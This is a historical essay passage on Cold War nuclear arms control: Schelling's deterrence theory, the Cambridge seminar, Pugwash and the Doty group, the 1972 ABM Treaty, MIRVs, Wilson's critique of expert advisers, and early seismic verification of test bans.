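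In the third case each missile carries three warheads that can hit separate targets, and each warhead again has a 0.7 probability of destroying its silo. The attacker can fire 34 missiles with 102 warheads, enough to aim one at every silo and destroy about 70. It keeps 66 missiles against the victim's 30, and can threaten the victim's cities with them if the victim retaliates. No country had deployed such missiles in 1960. Each side still starts with 100 missiles, so a treaty that counted only missiles would not capture the change.

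| Illustrative case | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles the attacker keeps | Missiles the victim keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead, probability 0.7 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| One warhead, hardened silos, probability 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Three warheads, probability 0.7 | 34 | 66 | about 30 |

The example leaves out bombers and submarines, and assumes that the victim's missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive. The victim could avoid losing them by firing on warning, but then a false alarm could start the war, so Schelling wanted forces that didn't have to be fired so quickly.

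In a remark quoted by Arms Control Wonk, Schelling said at the summer study that the arms race might have no limit if each side was building a force to strike first, but might level off if each was building one to retaliate. The same arithmetic helps to explain why. If an enemy doubled its force to 200 single-warhead missiles and aimed two at every silo, the country with weak silos would have only 9 missiles left and would have to respond. With the hardened silos it would have 64 left and would not need to respond.

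Good information could slow the race too. Schelling gave the example of two countries that each felt safe as long as the other had less than twice as many missiles. Both could stop at a modest level if they knew each other's numbers, but they might keep building indefinitely if they had to guess. Wiesner thought this was already happening. He wrote in 1960 that each country was running an arms race with itself, and in his later interview he said that American intelligence about Soviet forces had often merely reflected what the United States could do or was planning to do.

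### Why defending cities could be dangerous

A shield that defends cities can be worth far more to a country that starts a war than to one that is attacked. Suppose, again for illustration, that in the first case above one country can also shoot down 25 warheads heading for its cities. If the enemy attacks it with all 100, 75 get through and the shield makes little difference. If the country attacks first and destroys 70 of the enemy's missiles, only 5 of the remaining 30 get through. The enemy can see this, and so has reason to build more missiles or to plan on firing them sooner.

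*The emergence of cooperation* quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, according to whom most senior officers found this reasoning odd. It seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet missiles, and should leave its own cities undefended even if it could one day protect them. The theory did not object to defending missile sites, because that would help the missiles survive a first strike. Schelling counted this as a possible benefit of further weapons testing.

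Shelters raised a similar difficulty. Wiesner remembered Secretary of State John Foster Dulles objecting to the Gaither group's proposals that the Soviet Union would see Americans building shelters and suspect they were preparing for war. Schelling thought the American government disliked civil defence probably partly because it feared starting a shelter race, but he added that he was not trying to justify the dislike. The argument against shelters is weaker than the one against missile defences, because shelters also save lives in an accidental war or an attack that nobody could have deterred.

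### Reciprocal and tacit restraint

Schelling argued that much of arms control could be tacit, while most people imagined it as a treaty that diplomats negotiated in detail. One country would visibly refrain from doing something for as long as the other did the same. The two governments might never sign anything, but each would be deterred from resuming by the expectation that the other would then resume too.

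Schelling's main example was nuclear testing. The United States and the Soviet Union had both suspended tests without a formal agreement, and he thought this counted as arms control even though neither side could be certain that the other was observing the suspension. He found other examples too. American bombers on patrol kept to lines that Soviet observers could probably recognise. Neither country jammed the other's military communications, harassed its strategic forces or resorted to assassination.

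Limited wars provided more evidence, as in Korea, where the Americans and the Chinese had fought within unwritten limits. Schelling noticed that such limits were simple and often arbitrary, such as a border, a parallel of latitude or the difference between sending supplies and sending troops. Two enemies who could not talk openly were unlikely to settle independently on the same complicated rule. He therefore expected a ban on all nuclear tests to last longer than one that exempted certain sizes or altitudes, and a rule of "no nuclear weapons" in a limited war to hold better than "only small ones".

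Roger Fisher, a lawyer at the summer study, saw more use in vagueness. He pointed out that common law offences such as disorderly conduct are deliberately vague and work better as a result, and that restraint can become custom if most countries behave consistently. A vague norm can discourage many kinds of bad behaviour when the parties have years to develop it, but in a crisis a general needs to know exactly which limit the enemy will notice him breaking.

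Tacit restraint also requires each side to understand what the other is doing. If the United States spent more on protecting its missiles, the Soviet Union might see only a larger military budget. Schelling suggested choosing actions whose purpose was obvious, such as flying bombers in patterns that plainly protected them without bringing them closer to their targets. He also wanted the government to explain its policy consistently at home, since Soviet readers would notice, although he doubted that the Pentagon, the State Department and Congress could keep to one philosophy for long.

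He proposed preparing for crises by arranging who would contact whom and by stationing Soviet observers around the United States who could report at once that nothing unusual was happening. Ending a nuclear war might also require arms control, because a country that wanted to surrender would have to prove that it had disarmed.

The test moratorium showed how fragile such an arrangement could be. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. Schelling's theory predicted that if either side stopped abstaining, the other would too, but it could not predict when that would happen. The restraint on using nuclear weapons in limited wars lasted much longer, and Schelling told Congress in 1969 that the tradition of non-use was growing stronger every year.

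Members of the Cambridge group meant different things by stability. *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability* (Wilson, 2014) contrasts the strategists' static idea of a balance in which neither side would attack with the idea held by Wiesner, who had trained in control systems. Wiesner proposed comprehensive limits that would correct the arms race over time through feedback, somewhat as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. Schelling's own warning that technology would soon overturn any particular judgement is a good argument for Wiesner's version, which was also closer to disarmament. But deterrence through secure missiles was easier to achieve, because each country could start on it alone.

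### From Cambridge to the Kennedy administration

In the autumn of 1960 Schelling and Halperin tried out chapters of their book *Strategy and Arms Control* on the seminar. According to Epicenter, the participants included McGeorge Bundy, Walt Rostow, Henry Rowen, Carl Kaysen and Abram Chayes, all of whom took important posts under Kennedy. Bundy became national security adviser, and Kaysen later became his deputy. John McNaughton, another member, went to the Pentagon, and Wiesner became the president's science adviser. Schelling recalled that officials had the book within two weeks of the inauguration, and that many of them had already argued about it at the seminar's Monday night meetings.

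Other books reached a wider public. Brennan's *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security* expanded the Daedalus issue, which sold 20,000 copies and went into a second printing. Kennedy called the issue the "Bible" of arms control, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Arms Control Projects*, which gives no source. Hedley Bull's *The Control of the Arms Race*, published in London in 1961, gave British readers their own account of the subject.

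The hot line between Washington and Moscow is the most specific result that members claimed. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, reported that Rostow and Rowen, urged by the Harvard centre, had persuaded the American negotiator in Geneva to propose it. The two governments set it up in 1963. It matched Schelling's advice to arrange communications before a crisis, and it didn't require either side to give up weapons.

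Atkinson thinks one can rarely trace the influence of academic research on a president's administration so clearly. He relies heavily on an interview with Schelling, but the list of appointments does not depend on anyone's memory. It is harder to tell what these people changed, because officials were already interested in some of the same problems. American and Soviet delegations had discussed surprise attack in Geneva in 1958, and Schelling himself credited that official interest with much of the new thinking. Eisenhower had wanted a test ban before the seminar existed. The Cambridge specialists contributed a general theory that connected these concerns and gave officials a way to judge new proposals.

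The seminar's members also asked little of the armed services. Schelling hoped that the military might come to support arms control because it was compatible with a strong defence. The Kennedy administration kept adding missiles in silos and submarines, which the theory favoured because they could survive an attack. Some officials may have chosen them for that reason, but the services wanted them anyway. The seminar had no Soviet members, and the idea of stable deterrence still had to reach Moscow before it could support a treaty.

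### The disarmers' objections

The Daedalus issue also included an essay by the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm in favour of unilateral disarmament. Outside the Academy the argument was harsher. The sociologist Irving Horowitz called Schelling and his colleagues "new civilian militarists" with an interest in preserving a balance of terror. Other critics disliked the detached way economists discussed millions of deaths. Schelling later told Atkinson that he didn't mind being called a Cold Warrior, but that he had wanted deterrence to work in both directions so that there would be no war, and had never felt he had to apologise for it.

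Disarmers held that weapons themselves lead to war, because people are tempted to use them and because large military budgets give militarists prestige. They therefore expected even a safer deterrent to fail one day. Schelling replied that his critics were using a double standard. They thought governments too foolish to keep weapons without using them, yet wise enough to abolish all weapons and never start another arms race. Governments wise enough to disarm permanently, he argued, might also be wise enough to keep weapons without using them.

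This shows that disarmament is difficult too, but it doesn't show that deterrence can last. Deterrence has to work every year. At a hypothetical steady 1 per cent chance of nuclear war a year, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be about 40 per cent. Wiesner shared part of this worry, and warned in his foreword that another major war was certain if the world went on drifting.

Schelling's other, more persuasive reply was that countries would still know how to make weapons after total disarmament, and the fewer weapons there were, the more a country could gain by cheating. Ten hidden missiles matter little when each side has 100 well-protected ones, but they could be decisive when each side has admitted to five or none. He suggested that Americans had reacted fairly calmly to the first Soviet satellite because their forces were large enough that one surprise would not upset the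 balance. A disarmed world would therefore need very thorough inspection, which the Soviet Union had refused in 1946.

Brennan argued against unilateral disarmament by distinguishing physical survival from the survival of a country's political system and standard of living. He thought disarming alone might protect the first but hardly the others. Kissinger more bluntly called disarmament without Soviet guarantees "a form of surrender", according to the Harvard Crimson (1961). Neither argument applied to the many disarmers who wanted both sides to disarm together. The two arguments also left unsettled the complaint that the experts protected the military establishment they advised, which the historian Benjamin Wilson has since revived in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025).

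Schelling did not treat deterrence as a permanent solution. According to Burns in *Professors Predict Strong Likelihood Of a Nuclear War*, he told the 1974 Cambridge forum that nuclear arms control could begin if the two superpowers were willing to give up their nuclear weapons. He thought it might take 25 years for them to stop wanting these weapons.

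## From the seminar to the ABM Treaty of 1972

In 1960 neither superpower wanted limits on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences, the radars and interceptor rockets that shoot down incoming warheads. The Soviet Union was developing a system for Moscow, and the US Army hoped to build one for American cities. Twelve years later the two governments signed a treaty that left almost all their cities undefended. The Cambridge specialists had argued that defending cities could make striking first more attractive, and some of them spent much of the decade explaining this to Soviet scientists and officials in Washington.

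### Pugwash and the Doty group

American and Soviet scientists met mainly at the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for scientists from both blocs to discuss nuclear weapons together. Twenty-two scientists did so in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, at a meeting paid for by the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. Eleven more conferences followed by early 1964, and well over a hundred people attended the one in London in 1962.

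Participants met in private and spoke for themselves, not for their governments. Officials could still follow the discussions, because Soviet scientists needed permission to attend and several of the Americans advised the White House. Wiesner and Rostow attended the Moscow conference of late 1960, shortly before they joined the Kennedy administration, and talked there with Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister. According to the historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in Kennedy's White House, Kuznetsov warned that the Soviet Union would respond to any large American rearmament. Rostow answered that new American weapons would make deterrence more stable, so the Soviet Union ought to welcome them. Kuznetsov dismissed this argument, with some reason, since the Americans making it would soon help their government buy the missiles.

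The Nobel Committee gave the 1995 Peace Prize to Pugwash and its long-serving secretary-general, the physicist Joseph Rotblat. The historians Kraft and Sachse take the prize as a sign of the organisation's long-term relevance to arms control, though it is better evidence of reputation than of influence on any particular treaty.

A conference of a hundred people from many countries was a poor place to discuss missile defence in detail. The Soviet-American Disarmament Study group was smaller and involved only the two superpowers. People often called it the Doty group, after Paul Doty, the Harvard biochemist who chaired the American side. It began in 1965 and met for ten years, according to *The emergence of cooperation*, and for much of that time the American Academy of Arts and Sciences supported it.

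The physicist Richard Garwin belonged to the group and described it in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025). In Moscow, the group met at the headquarters of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, among other places. Sometimes all the Soviet members left for other business, and the Americans went on talking among themselves. Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist, assured them that no word would be lost, which they took to mean that someone was recording them. Garwin also used to talk with Henry Kissinger in Kissinger's White House office before travelling.

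So the group's secrecy kept out the press and the public, but not the two governments. Their access made the meetings less candid than Track Two meetings are supposed to be in theory, at least for the Soviet members, who could hardly criticise their own government's weapons in front of a microphone. It may also have helped the Americans, who wanted Soviet officials to hear their argument. In 1980 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences took over the group's work and met Soviet scientists once or twice a year. Doty was again among the founders.

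### A four-page paper at Udaipur

Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann brought the case against missile defence to Pugwash at its twelfth conference, held in Udaipur, India, from 27 January to 1 February 1964. Ruina, an engineer, had recently run the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, and Gell-Mann was a theoretical physicist at the California Institute of Technology. In "Ballistic Missile Defense and the Arms Race", which takes up only four pages of the printed proceedings, they warned that missile defences would speed up the arms race and argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would do better to limit them.

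A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a country believes it can deter an attack if 50 of its warheads would reach their targets. Its enemy then builds 100 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. The country can restore its deterrent by adding 100 warheads, which requires refitting only 50 missiles if each can carry three warheads instead of one. The enemy has paid for 100 interceptors and is no safer. If war comes and the interceptors work badly, as many as 150 warheads may land instead of 50. Light, cheap decoys make defense even harder, because the defender has to shoot at anything that might be a warhead.

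Soviet specialists did not accept this at first. In October 1964 Nikolai Talensky, a Soviet general who took part in Pugwash, published an article in favour of missile defences, arguing that a country able to protect itself did not have to depend on its enemy's goodwill. This was a reasonable objection. Mutual deterrence requires a government to leave its people exposed and trust the other side's leaders to act sensibly, and the Soviet Union had lost more than twenty million people in a war that began with a surprise attack. In November 1964 the Soviet army paraded what appeared to be the interceptor for the Moscow system, which NATO called Galosh.

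The idea also had opponents in Washington. In October 1964, Wiesner and the physicist Herbert York, who had directed the Pentagon's research under Eisenhower, published an article in *Scientific American* arguing that the arms race had no technical solution and doubting that missile defence could work. *The emergence of cooperation* records that Paul Nitze, by then secretary of the navy, called the article "outrageous" and "an example of dirty pool".

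### Kosygin, Sentinel and the Senate

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence under Kennedy and Johnson, came to share the critics' view. He spoke of an "action-reaction phenomenon" in which each country built weapons in response to the other's, and of a "mad momentum" that made governments buy any nuclear weapon that worked. The military and many members of Congress wanted an ABM system, so in January 1967 McNamara took a group of past and present presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors, including Wiesner and York, to see Johnson. By York's account, nobody in the room recommended building a defence against a Soviet attack.

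That June, Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, and asked McNamara to explain the argument. McNamara said that if the Soviet Union kept building defences, the United States would respond with more offensive missiles. As McNamara remembered it, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack immoral. Kosygin had told reporters in London a few months earlier that a defensive system saved lives and was not a cause of the arms race. According to Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, an essay on the politics of arms control, Moscow turned down Johnson's approaches about substantive talks until late in his presidency.

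McNamara then lost the argument at home as well. In September 1967 he gave a speech about the dangers of the action-reaction cycle, and at the end he announced that the United States would build a light ABM system, Sentinel, against a possible Chinese attack. The plan was for fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii. Some of the sites were near large cities, where residents objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby.

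Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in 1969. Safeguard would use the same components, mainly to protect American Minuteman missile silos, but also to protect Washington. This change was awkward for critics who had relied on stability theory, according to which protecting missiles was desirable and only protecting cities was harmful. They could answer that Safeguard still included an area defence that a later government might expand. But much of their testimony in Congress was about whether the radars would survive an attack and whether the system would work.

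Hans Bethe, York and other former government advisers spoke against the programme. The strategist Herman Kahn, who supported it, complained that about ninety per cent of the scientists who usually spoke in public or consulted part-time on defence were opposed. Donald Brennan, who had edited the *Daedalus* issue on arms control, also favoured missile defence, and mocked reliance on "mutual assured destruction" by pointing out that its initials spelled MAD.

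*The emergence of cooperation* quotes the political scientist Michael Brenner, who admired the opponents' testimony. He thought they had carefully separated scientific questions from matters of personal judgement and had discredited the assumption that more arms meant more security. Safeguard survived in the Senate that August by a single vote. Cameron attributes the size of the opposition largely to anger over Vietnam, which had turned many Americans against military programmes in general. The scientists gave senators respectable technical reasons to vote no, but probably could not have persuaded so many of them to do so in 1964.

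### What the treaty allowed and forbade

The strategic arms limitation talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and soon stalled. By this time the two governments had reversed their positions. The Soviet delegation wanted a treaty limiting American ABM systems, while Nixon wanted to use Safeguard as leverage to stop the growth of Soviet offensive forces. In May 1971 they agreed to combine a treaty on defences with a looser arrangement on offensive weapons, and Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed both in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

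The ABM Treaty prohibited each side from building a missile defence of its whole country. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Neither could develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large radar in the interior could guide interceptors. Each side would verify compliance with its own satellites and other means of observation, and promised not to interfere with the other's. A standing commission would deal with complaints. The treaty had no expiry date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

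In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States finished a Safeguard base in North Dakota, ran it for a few months and closed it.

A separate Interim Agreement froze offensive missile launchers for five years at roughly 1,050 American and 1,600 Soviet land-based launchers, with further ceilings for submarines. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, but it did not cover warheads or bombers, and the United States had more of both.

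In his 1991 essay for Daedalus, Doty called the ABM Treaty the archetype of arms control and said that it had met all three of the field's original aims, which were to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and less expensive to prepare for. His claim about cost is the easiest to defend, since both countries avoided a very expensive competition in interceptors. His claim about destructiveness is doubtful, because a treaty that leaves cities exposed can make a war less destructive only if it holds down the number of warheads, and that number kept rising.

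### Why Moscow changed its mind

Between 1967 and 1970, the Soviet position changed to reflect an argument that American experts had made in papers years earlier. Adler argues that Soviet experts absorbed it through meetings like those at Udaipur and Moscow, and that American diplomacy then reinforced it. Some of the evidence in *The emergence of cooperation* supports this. In the early 1960s, RAND analysts had found that Soviet military planners had no interest in the technical approach to arms control. Other writers noticed more interest after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The scholar Christopher Bluth argued that Soviet military doctrine began to change in 1964 and 1965, before the United States had decided to deploy any missile defence. In support, Adler cites a flurry of Soviet articles from those years about possible changes in doctrine. But articles about doctrine in general do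 not show that Soviet experts had accepted the case against defending cities.

Better evidence came a decade after the treaty. In March 1983, Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, and a group of Soviet scientists led by Velikhov replied with an open letter to their American colleagues. In the physicist Frank von Hippel's paraphrase in Peace Magazine, they recalled the discussions that had led to the 1972 treaty and the shared conclusion that defences would only produce another arms race, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. Soviet scientists were by then using the argument their predecessors had resisted, and they traced it to those earlier discussions. They also had an obvious interest in stopping Reagan's programme. The letter shows that they had learned the argument, but it does not show that the argument had influenced the Politburo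 in 1970.

Adler also lists Soviet motives that had little to do with persuasion. The leadership saw that the Americans had a strong lead in technology and that multiple warheads were about to change the strategic balance. It wanted the United States to recognise the Soviet Union as an equal, and hoped to improve its position in weapons the agreements left out. It also hoped for détente, more influence abroad, and savings to spend on the civilian economy.

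The American lead is the most serious rival explanation because it emerged at the same time as the Soviet position changed. When Kosygin defended missile defences in 1967, only the Soviet Union was building them. By 1970 Congress had funded an American system with better radars and interceptors, and the Soviet Union had built only part of what it had planned around Moscow. Even a government unaware of stability theory would then have had good reason to propose a ban. The timing test depends on new ideas appearing while the balance of power stays the same, so it cannot separate the two explanations here.

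The treaty's terms are slightly better evidence of Soviet thinking. A government that only needed time to catch up would have had reason to prefer a temporary limit, like the one both sides accepted on offensive missiles. The Soviet Union instead accepted a permanent limit on defences that also covered systems nobody had yet built. This suggests that at least some people in Moscow had come to see a contest in defences as futile in itself, although they may have learned this as much from the poor performance of their own interceptors as from American professors.

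Cameron doubts that the search for stability explains the American side either. He argues that both governments used arms control to contain threats to their joint dominance, such as a nuclear-armed West Germany, the spread of the bomb to poorer countries, and growing discontent among allies and at home. Nixon publicly repeated the arms controllers' arguments after returning from Moscow, but privately he shared many of his conservative critics' doubts. He signed because Congress was unlikely to pay for enough new weapons to match the Soviet build-up, and because he needed a success for what he called the "peace issue" before the coming election. Hedley Bull, the British theorist of arms control, wrote in 1976 that the treaties of this period served the superpowers' interest in "the existing distribution of power".

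These motives explain why two governments wanted an agreement in 1972, but not why they chose this one. Nixon would have settled for a freeze on Soviet missiles, and détente could have been based on trade or on the borders of Germany. The experts had already worked out that defences were suitable to limit and had explained why to people on both sides. A ban on ABM sites was also easy to verify, since the radars took years to build and showed up clearly in satellite photographs. The experts therefore have a good claim to credit for the treaty's content. It is much less clear whether the treaty would have been signed without the American technical lead and the Vietnam War.

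### Multiple warheads and Schelling's complaint

The agreements of 1972 did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. American engineers had developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets. They did so partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, a reason that largely disappeared once the treaty restricted those defences. The United States kept deploying MIRVs anyway, and the Soviet Union began deploying its own a few years later. According to Cameron, the Nixon administration expected to have around 3,200 separately targetable warheads when the Interim Agreement expired in 1977.

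Banning MIRVs was difficult partly because compliance was hard to verify. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside each missile. In 1970 each government proposed a ban that the other was almost certain to refuse. The American version required inspectors on Soviet territory. The Soviet version prohibited producing and deploying MIRVs but allowed flight tests, which the United States had already carried out and the Soviet Union had not. Kissinger, who had helped run the *Daedalus* project in 1960 and now directed American policy, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

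By Schelling's own standard this omission was grave, because accurate missiles with several warheads each make a first strike tempting. Yet his 1985 article, "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?", praised the 1972 agreements and placed the decline after them. According to Cameron, Schelling complained that negotiators had since argued over the numbers of weapons and ignored their character. He thought they should have asked how many warheads each side had for every target, how accurate and fast the weapons were, and whether a commander could recall them after launch. The complaint is convincing, but the fault he described was already present in 1972, when negotiators counted launchers and left the more dangerous technology alone.

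Cameron has a political explanation for this neglect. The United States had promised to defend its allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, and for years had told them that its superior forces made this possible. When the Soviet Union caught up in numbers, American officials felt they had to keep a lead in quality, even though they were unsure it would matter in a war. "To our allies and the public, appearances matter," Nixon told his National Security Council. New weapons also won support at home. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, insisted on improving American forces alongside the agreements, and the administration continued work on a new land-based missile, the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber. On this account, the technological arms race that dismayed Schelling was partly a concession made to secure the treaty he admired.

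The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years and remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave, saying it needed defences against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have removed multiple warheads from land-based missiles but had never come into force.

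### Wilson's case against the advisers

Benjamin Wilson, the Harvard historian who had earlier traced the Cambridge group's disputes over "stability", has since written the fullest attack on the idea that these experts restrained the arms race. *Strange Stability* (Wilson, 2025) calls that idea "the myth of technocratic restraint". Wilson disputes the usual account, in which independent scientists discovered the logic of stable deterrence and used it to hold back the military. He disputes both that they discovered this logic and that they were independent.

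Wilson told the Harvard Gazette that American strategists were discussing how to protect retaliatory weapons before they talked about strategic stability, so they can't have derived the policy from the concept. Later they applied the concept flexibly and sometimes inconsistently, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. The Safeguard debate fits this description fairly well, since many people who had approved of protecting missiles in 1960 opposed a system meant to do that in 1969.

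Wilson also studies where the words came from. Lawyers and criminologists had long used "deterrence" for the effect of punishment on would-be criminals. Wilson finds that the term entered the nuclear debate in September 1951 with Senator Brien McMahon, who had led the Justice Department's criminal division in the 1930s and was now arguing that the United States should mass-produce thousands of atomic weapons. "Stability", in his account, was also a metaphor from fields unconnected with strategy. This is good evidence against the belief that weapons technology dictated the concept. It does not show that the concept is wrong, because scientists often borrow useful metaphors from other fields. Skipped History, in *Preparing for Peace by Preparing for Nuclear War*, summarises Wilson as saying that people with no training in nuclear strategy invented stability in the 1950s, but hardly anyone at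 the time could have trained them.

The charge about money is more damaging. Wilson says the advisers represented powerful institutions, including very successful weapons contractors, whose interests influenced their arguments. He calls the advisers "R&D elites" because, whatever else they disagreed about, they always wanted more research and development. Publishers Weekly's *Strange Stability* (2025), a favourable review of the book, reports that the scientists who advised the government and warned the public were also developing weapons for private companies and federally funded projects. They criticised official policy on technical grounds that implied a need for further research.

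Wilson calls the result "development without deployment". An adviser could oppose building a weapon and still recommend working on it, which kept the laboratories busy and let him appear in public as a critic. The ABM Treaty matches this pattern, since it stopped both countries from deploying a national defence but let them keep developing and testing fixed, land-based systems at agreed ranges. American research on missile defence continued throughout the 1970s, and Reagan's programme could build on it.

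Wilson relies on the scientists' private letters, unclassified government records and financial papers. Matias (2026), a technology researcher who says he is no historian, retells one case from Wilson's book in his essay *Strange Stability*. In March 1968 Bethe and Garwin published an article in *Scientific American* that helped to start the public campaign against ABM systems and later became a model for scientists who wanted to speak out. According to Wilson, the draft they submitted had supported the weapon, and the magazine's editors guided them towards opposing it. Both men also had contracts with weapons makers at the time, which the activists who admired them did not know.

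The case is awkward for Bethe and Garwin, and it matters for the treaty because Garwin belonged to the Doty group and talked with Kissinger before going to Moscow. But it doesn't show that contractors determined what the two men wrote. The published article opposed a weapon that contractors wanted to build, and the editors seem to have influenced it more than any company did. A stricter test would compare advisers with and without contracts, to see whether they differed on ABM systems or only on research budgets.

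Wilson finally accuses the advisers of closing off disarmament as an option. He says they worked hard to argue that it was utopian, impossible to verify and destabilising, and observes that this conclusion suited their employers. Some advisers intensely disliked the idea of disarmament. Publishers Weekly quotes one who told a student protester in 1974, "I don't think finding ways of killing people is necessarily bad for society."

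### How much the advisers mattered

Reviewers have mostly welcomed the book. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, agrees with Wilson that the defence complex co-opted the liberal scientists who had set out to restrain it. A February 2026 review in *Foreign Affairs* was more sceptical. According to the summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *Strange Stability* (2026), the review credits these thinkers with giving policymakers valuable frameworks but finds that they influenced nuclear decisions less than people commonly believe.

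This limits Wilson's claim as much as it limits the heroic story. If the advisers had little power over decisions, they deserve little credit for the treaty and little blame for the weapons that followed. The record of the 1960s partly supports the reviewer. Johnson approved Sentinel after his assembled science advisers had declined to recommend a defence against the Soviet Union, and Nixon got Safeguard through the Senate although most scientists who spoke in public opposed it. On MIRVs, the services and the alliance commitments Cameron describes pushed in the same direction as the laboratories, so it is hard to say that the laboratories' supporters changed the outcome.

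The advisers' defenders can also point out that an argument can be sound whatever the interests of the person making it. Decoys can fool interceptors whether or not the physicist who says so consults for a missile company, and other physicists can check the calculation. The claim that disarmament would be unstable is harder to check, because it depends on guesses about how governments would behave in a world nobody has seen. An adviser's income could affect those guesses without his noticing. Wilson thinks some of the scientists served the weapons complex without realising it.

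He is less persuasive in claiming that the advisers closed off disarmament. To show this, he would need to identify a point when the two governments might have accepted disarmament but expert advice stopped them. The Soviet Union had refused thorough inspection in 1946 and was still refusing it in the 1960s, and American officials had their own reasons for keeping the bomb. One more vote in the Senate could have stopped Safeguard in August 1969, but disarmament never came that close to being adopted.

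## Scientists and the verification of nuclear test bans, 1958 and 1986

Satellites could check compliance with the ABM Treaty, but a small underground nuclear explosion may leave little for them to photograph. A ban on all nuclear tests therefore depended on whether seismologists could tell such an explosion from an earthquake. Soviet and American scientists worked on this question together in 1958, when their governments sent them to Geneva, and again in 1986, when an American environmental group organised and paid for the American part.

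### The Geneva network

Fallout made nuclear testing a political issue. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. By 1957 both superpowers were discussing a ban, but the United States wanted to agree on a control system first, and the Soviet Union wanted to stop testing first. Khrushchev resisted technical talks because he thought the question was political. He gave way in May 1958, after Eisenhower wrote that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) points out that the two governments understood this sentence differently. The Soviet government expected the experts to deal with formalities on the way to a treaty, while the American government expected them to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

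The Conference of Experts met from 1 July to 21 August 1958. James Fisk, one of Eisenhower's science advisers, led the American delegation, Sir William Penney led the British, and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet. Canada, France, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania also sent scientists, though Herbert Scoville of the CIA wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the meeting was in effect between the Soviet Union and the West. The State Department sent three junior observers, but the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. Secretary of State Dulles told reporters that he did not expect the American scientists to need political guidance.

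They agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and the sea. Underground tests were harder, because a well-buried explosion can be detected from a distance only by its seismic waves. The fastest of these, the P-wave, travels through the earth's interior much as sound travels through air. If several stations record when it arrives, a seismologist can work out where it came from.

The experts relied on "first motion", the direction in which the ground moves when the P-wave arrives, to identify the source. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. The method works only if the signal stands out from the background noise, so detecting smaller explosions would require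 more stations.

Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to detect tests in the atmosphere, and thought existing earthquake stations could monitor underground ones. The Western scientists estimated that existing stations could identify 90 per cent of events only if the events were at least as strong as a 20-kiloton explosion, somewhat larger than the Hiroshima bomb. They also objected that switching a few wires at a station could make an upward movement look like a downward one. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations, which Fedorov called unacceptable.

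The conference settled on Penney's compromise, a network of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. Penney expected it to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. That would leave between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year that might have been explosions, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, they would have to search 40 to 80 square miles each time. The experts did not agree on who would order inspections. The Western delegates wanted one after every suspicious event, while the Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

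Eugene Rabinowitch of the Franck committee hoped this success meant that scientists from all countries could find a common language. But the experts had based their figures for underground tests on a single explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957.

### The new figures of 1959

In October 1958, two months after the conference, the United States carried out more underground explosions in Nevada, in a series called Hardtack II. On 5 January 1959 the American negotiator told Tsarapkin that, given the results, Penney's network would identify 90 per cent of events only from about 20 kilotons upwards, not from five as previously estimated. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that observers would probably be unable to distinguish 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year from a five-kiloton explosion, rather than the 20 to 100 estimated earlier. He expected 100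 to 500 of these to occur in the Soviet Union and China.

Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, soon raised another difficulty. If a country exploded a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of breaking, and the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker. A 300-kiloton explosion could look like a one-kiloton explosion. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction was more likely. The Soviet delegates were outraged and asked why a country that seriously wanted an agreement would spend money working out how to evade it.

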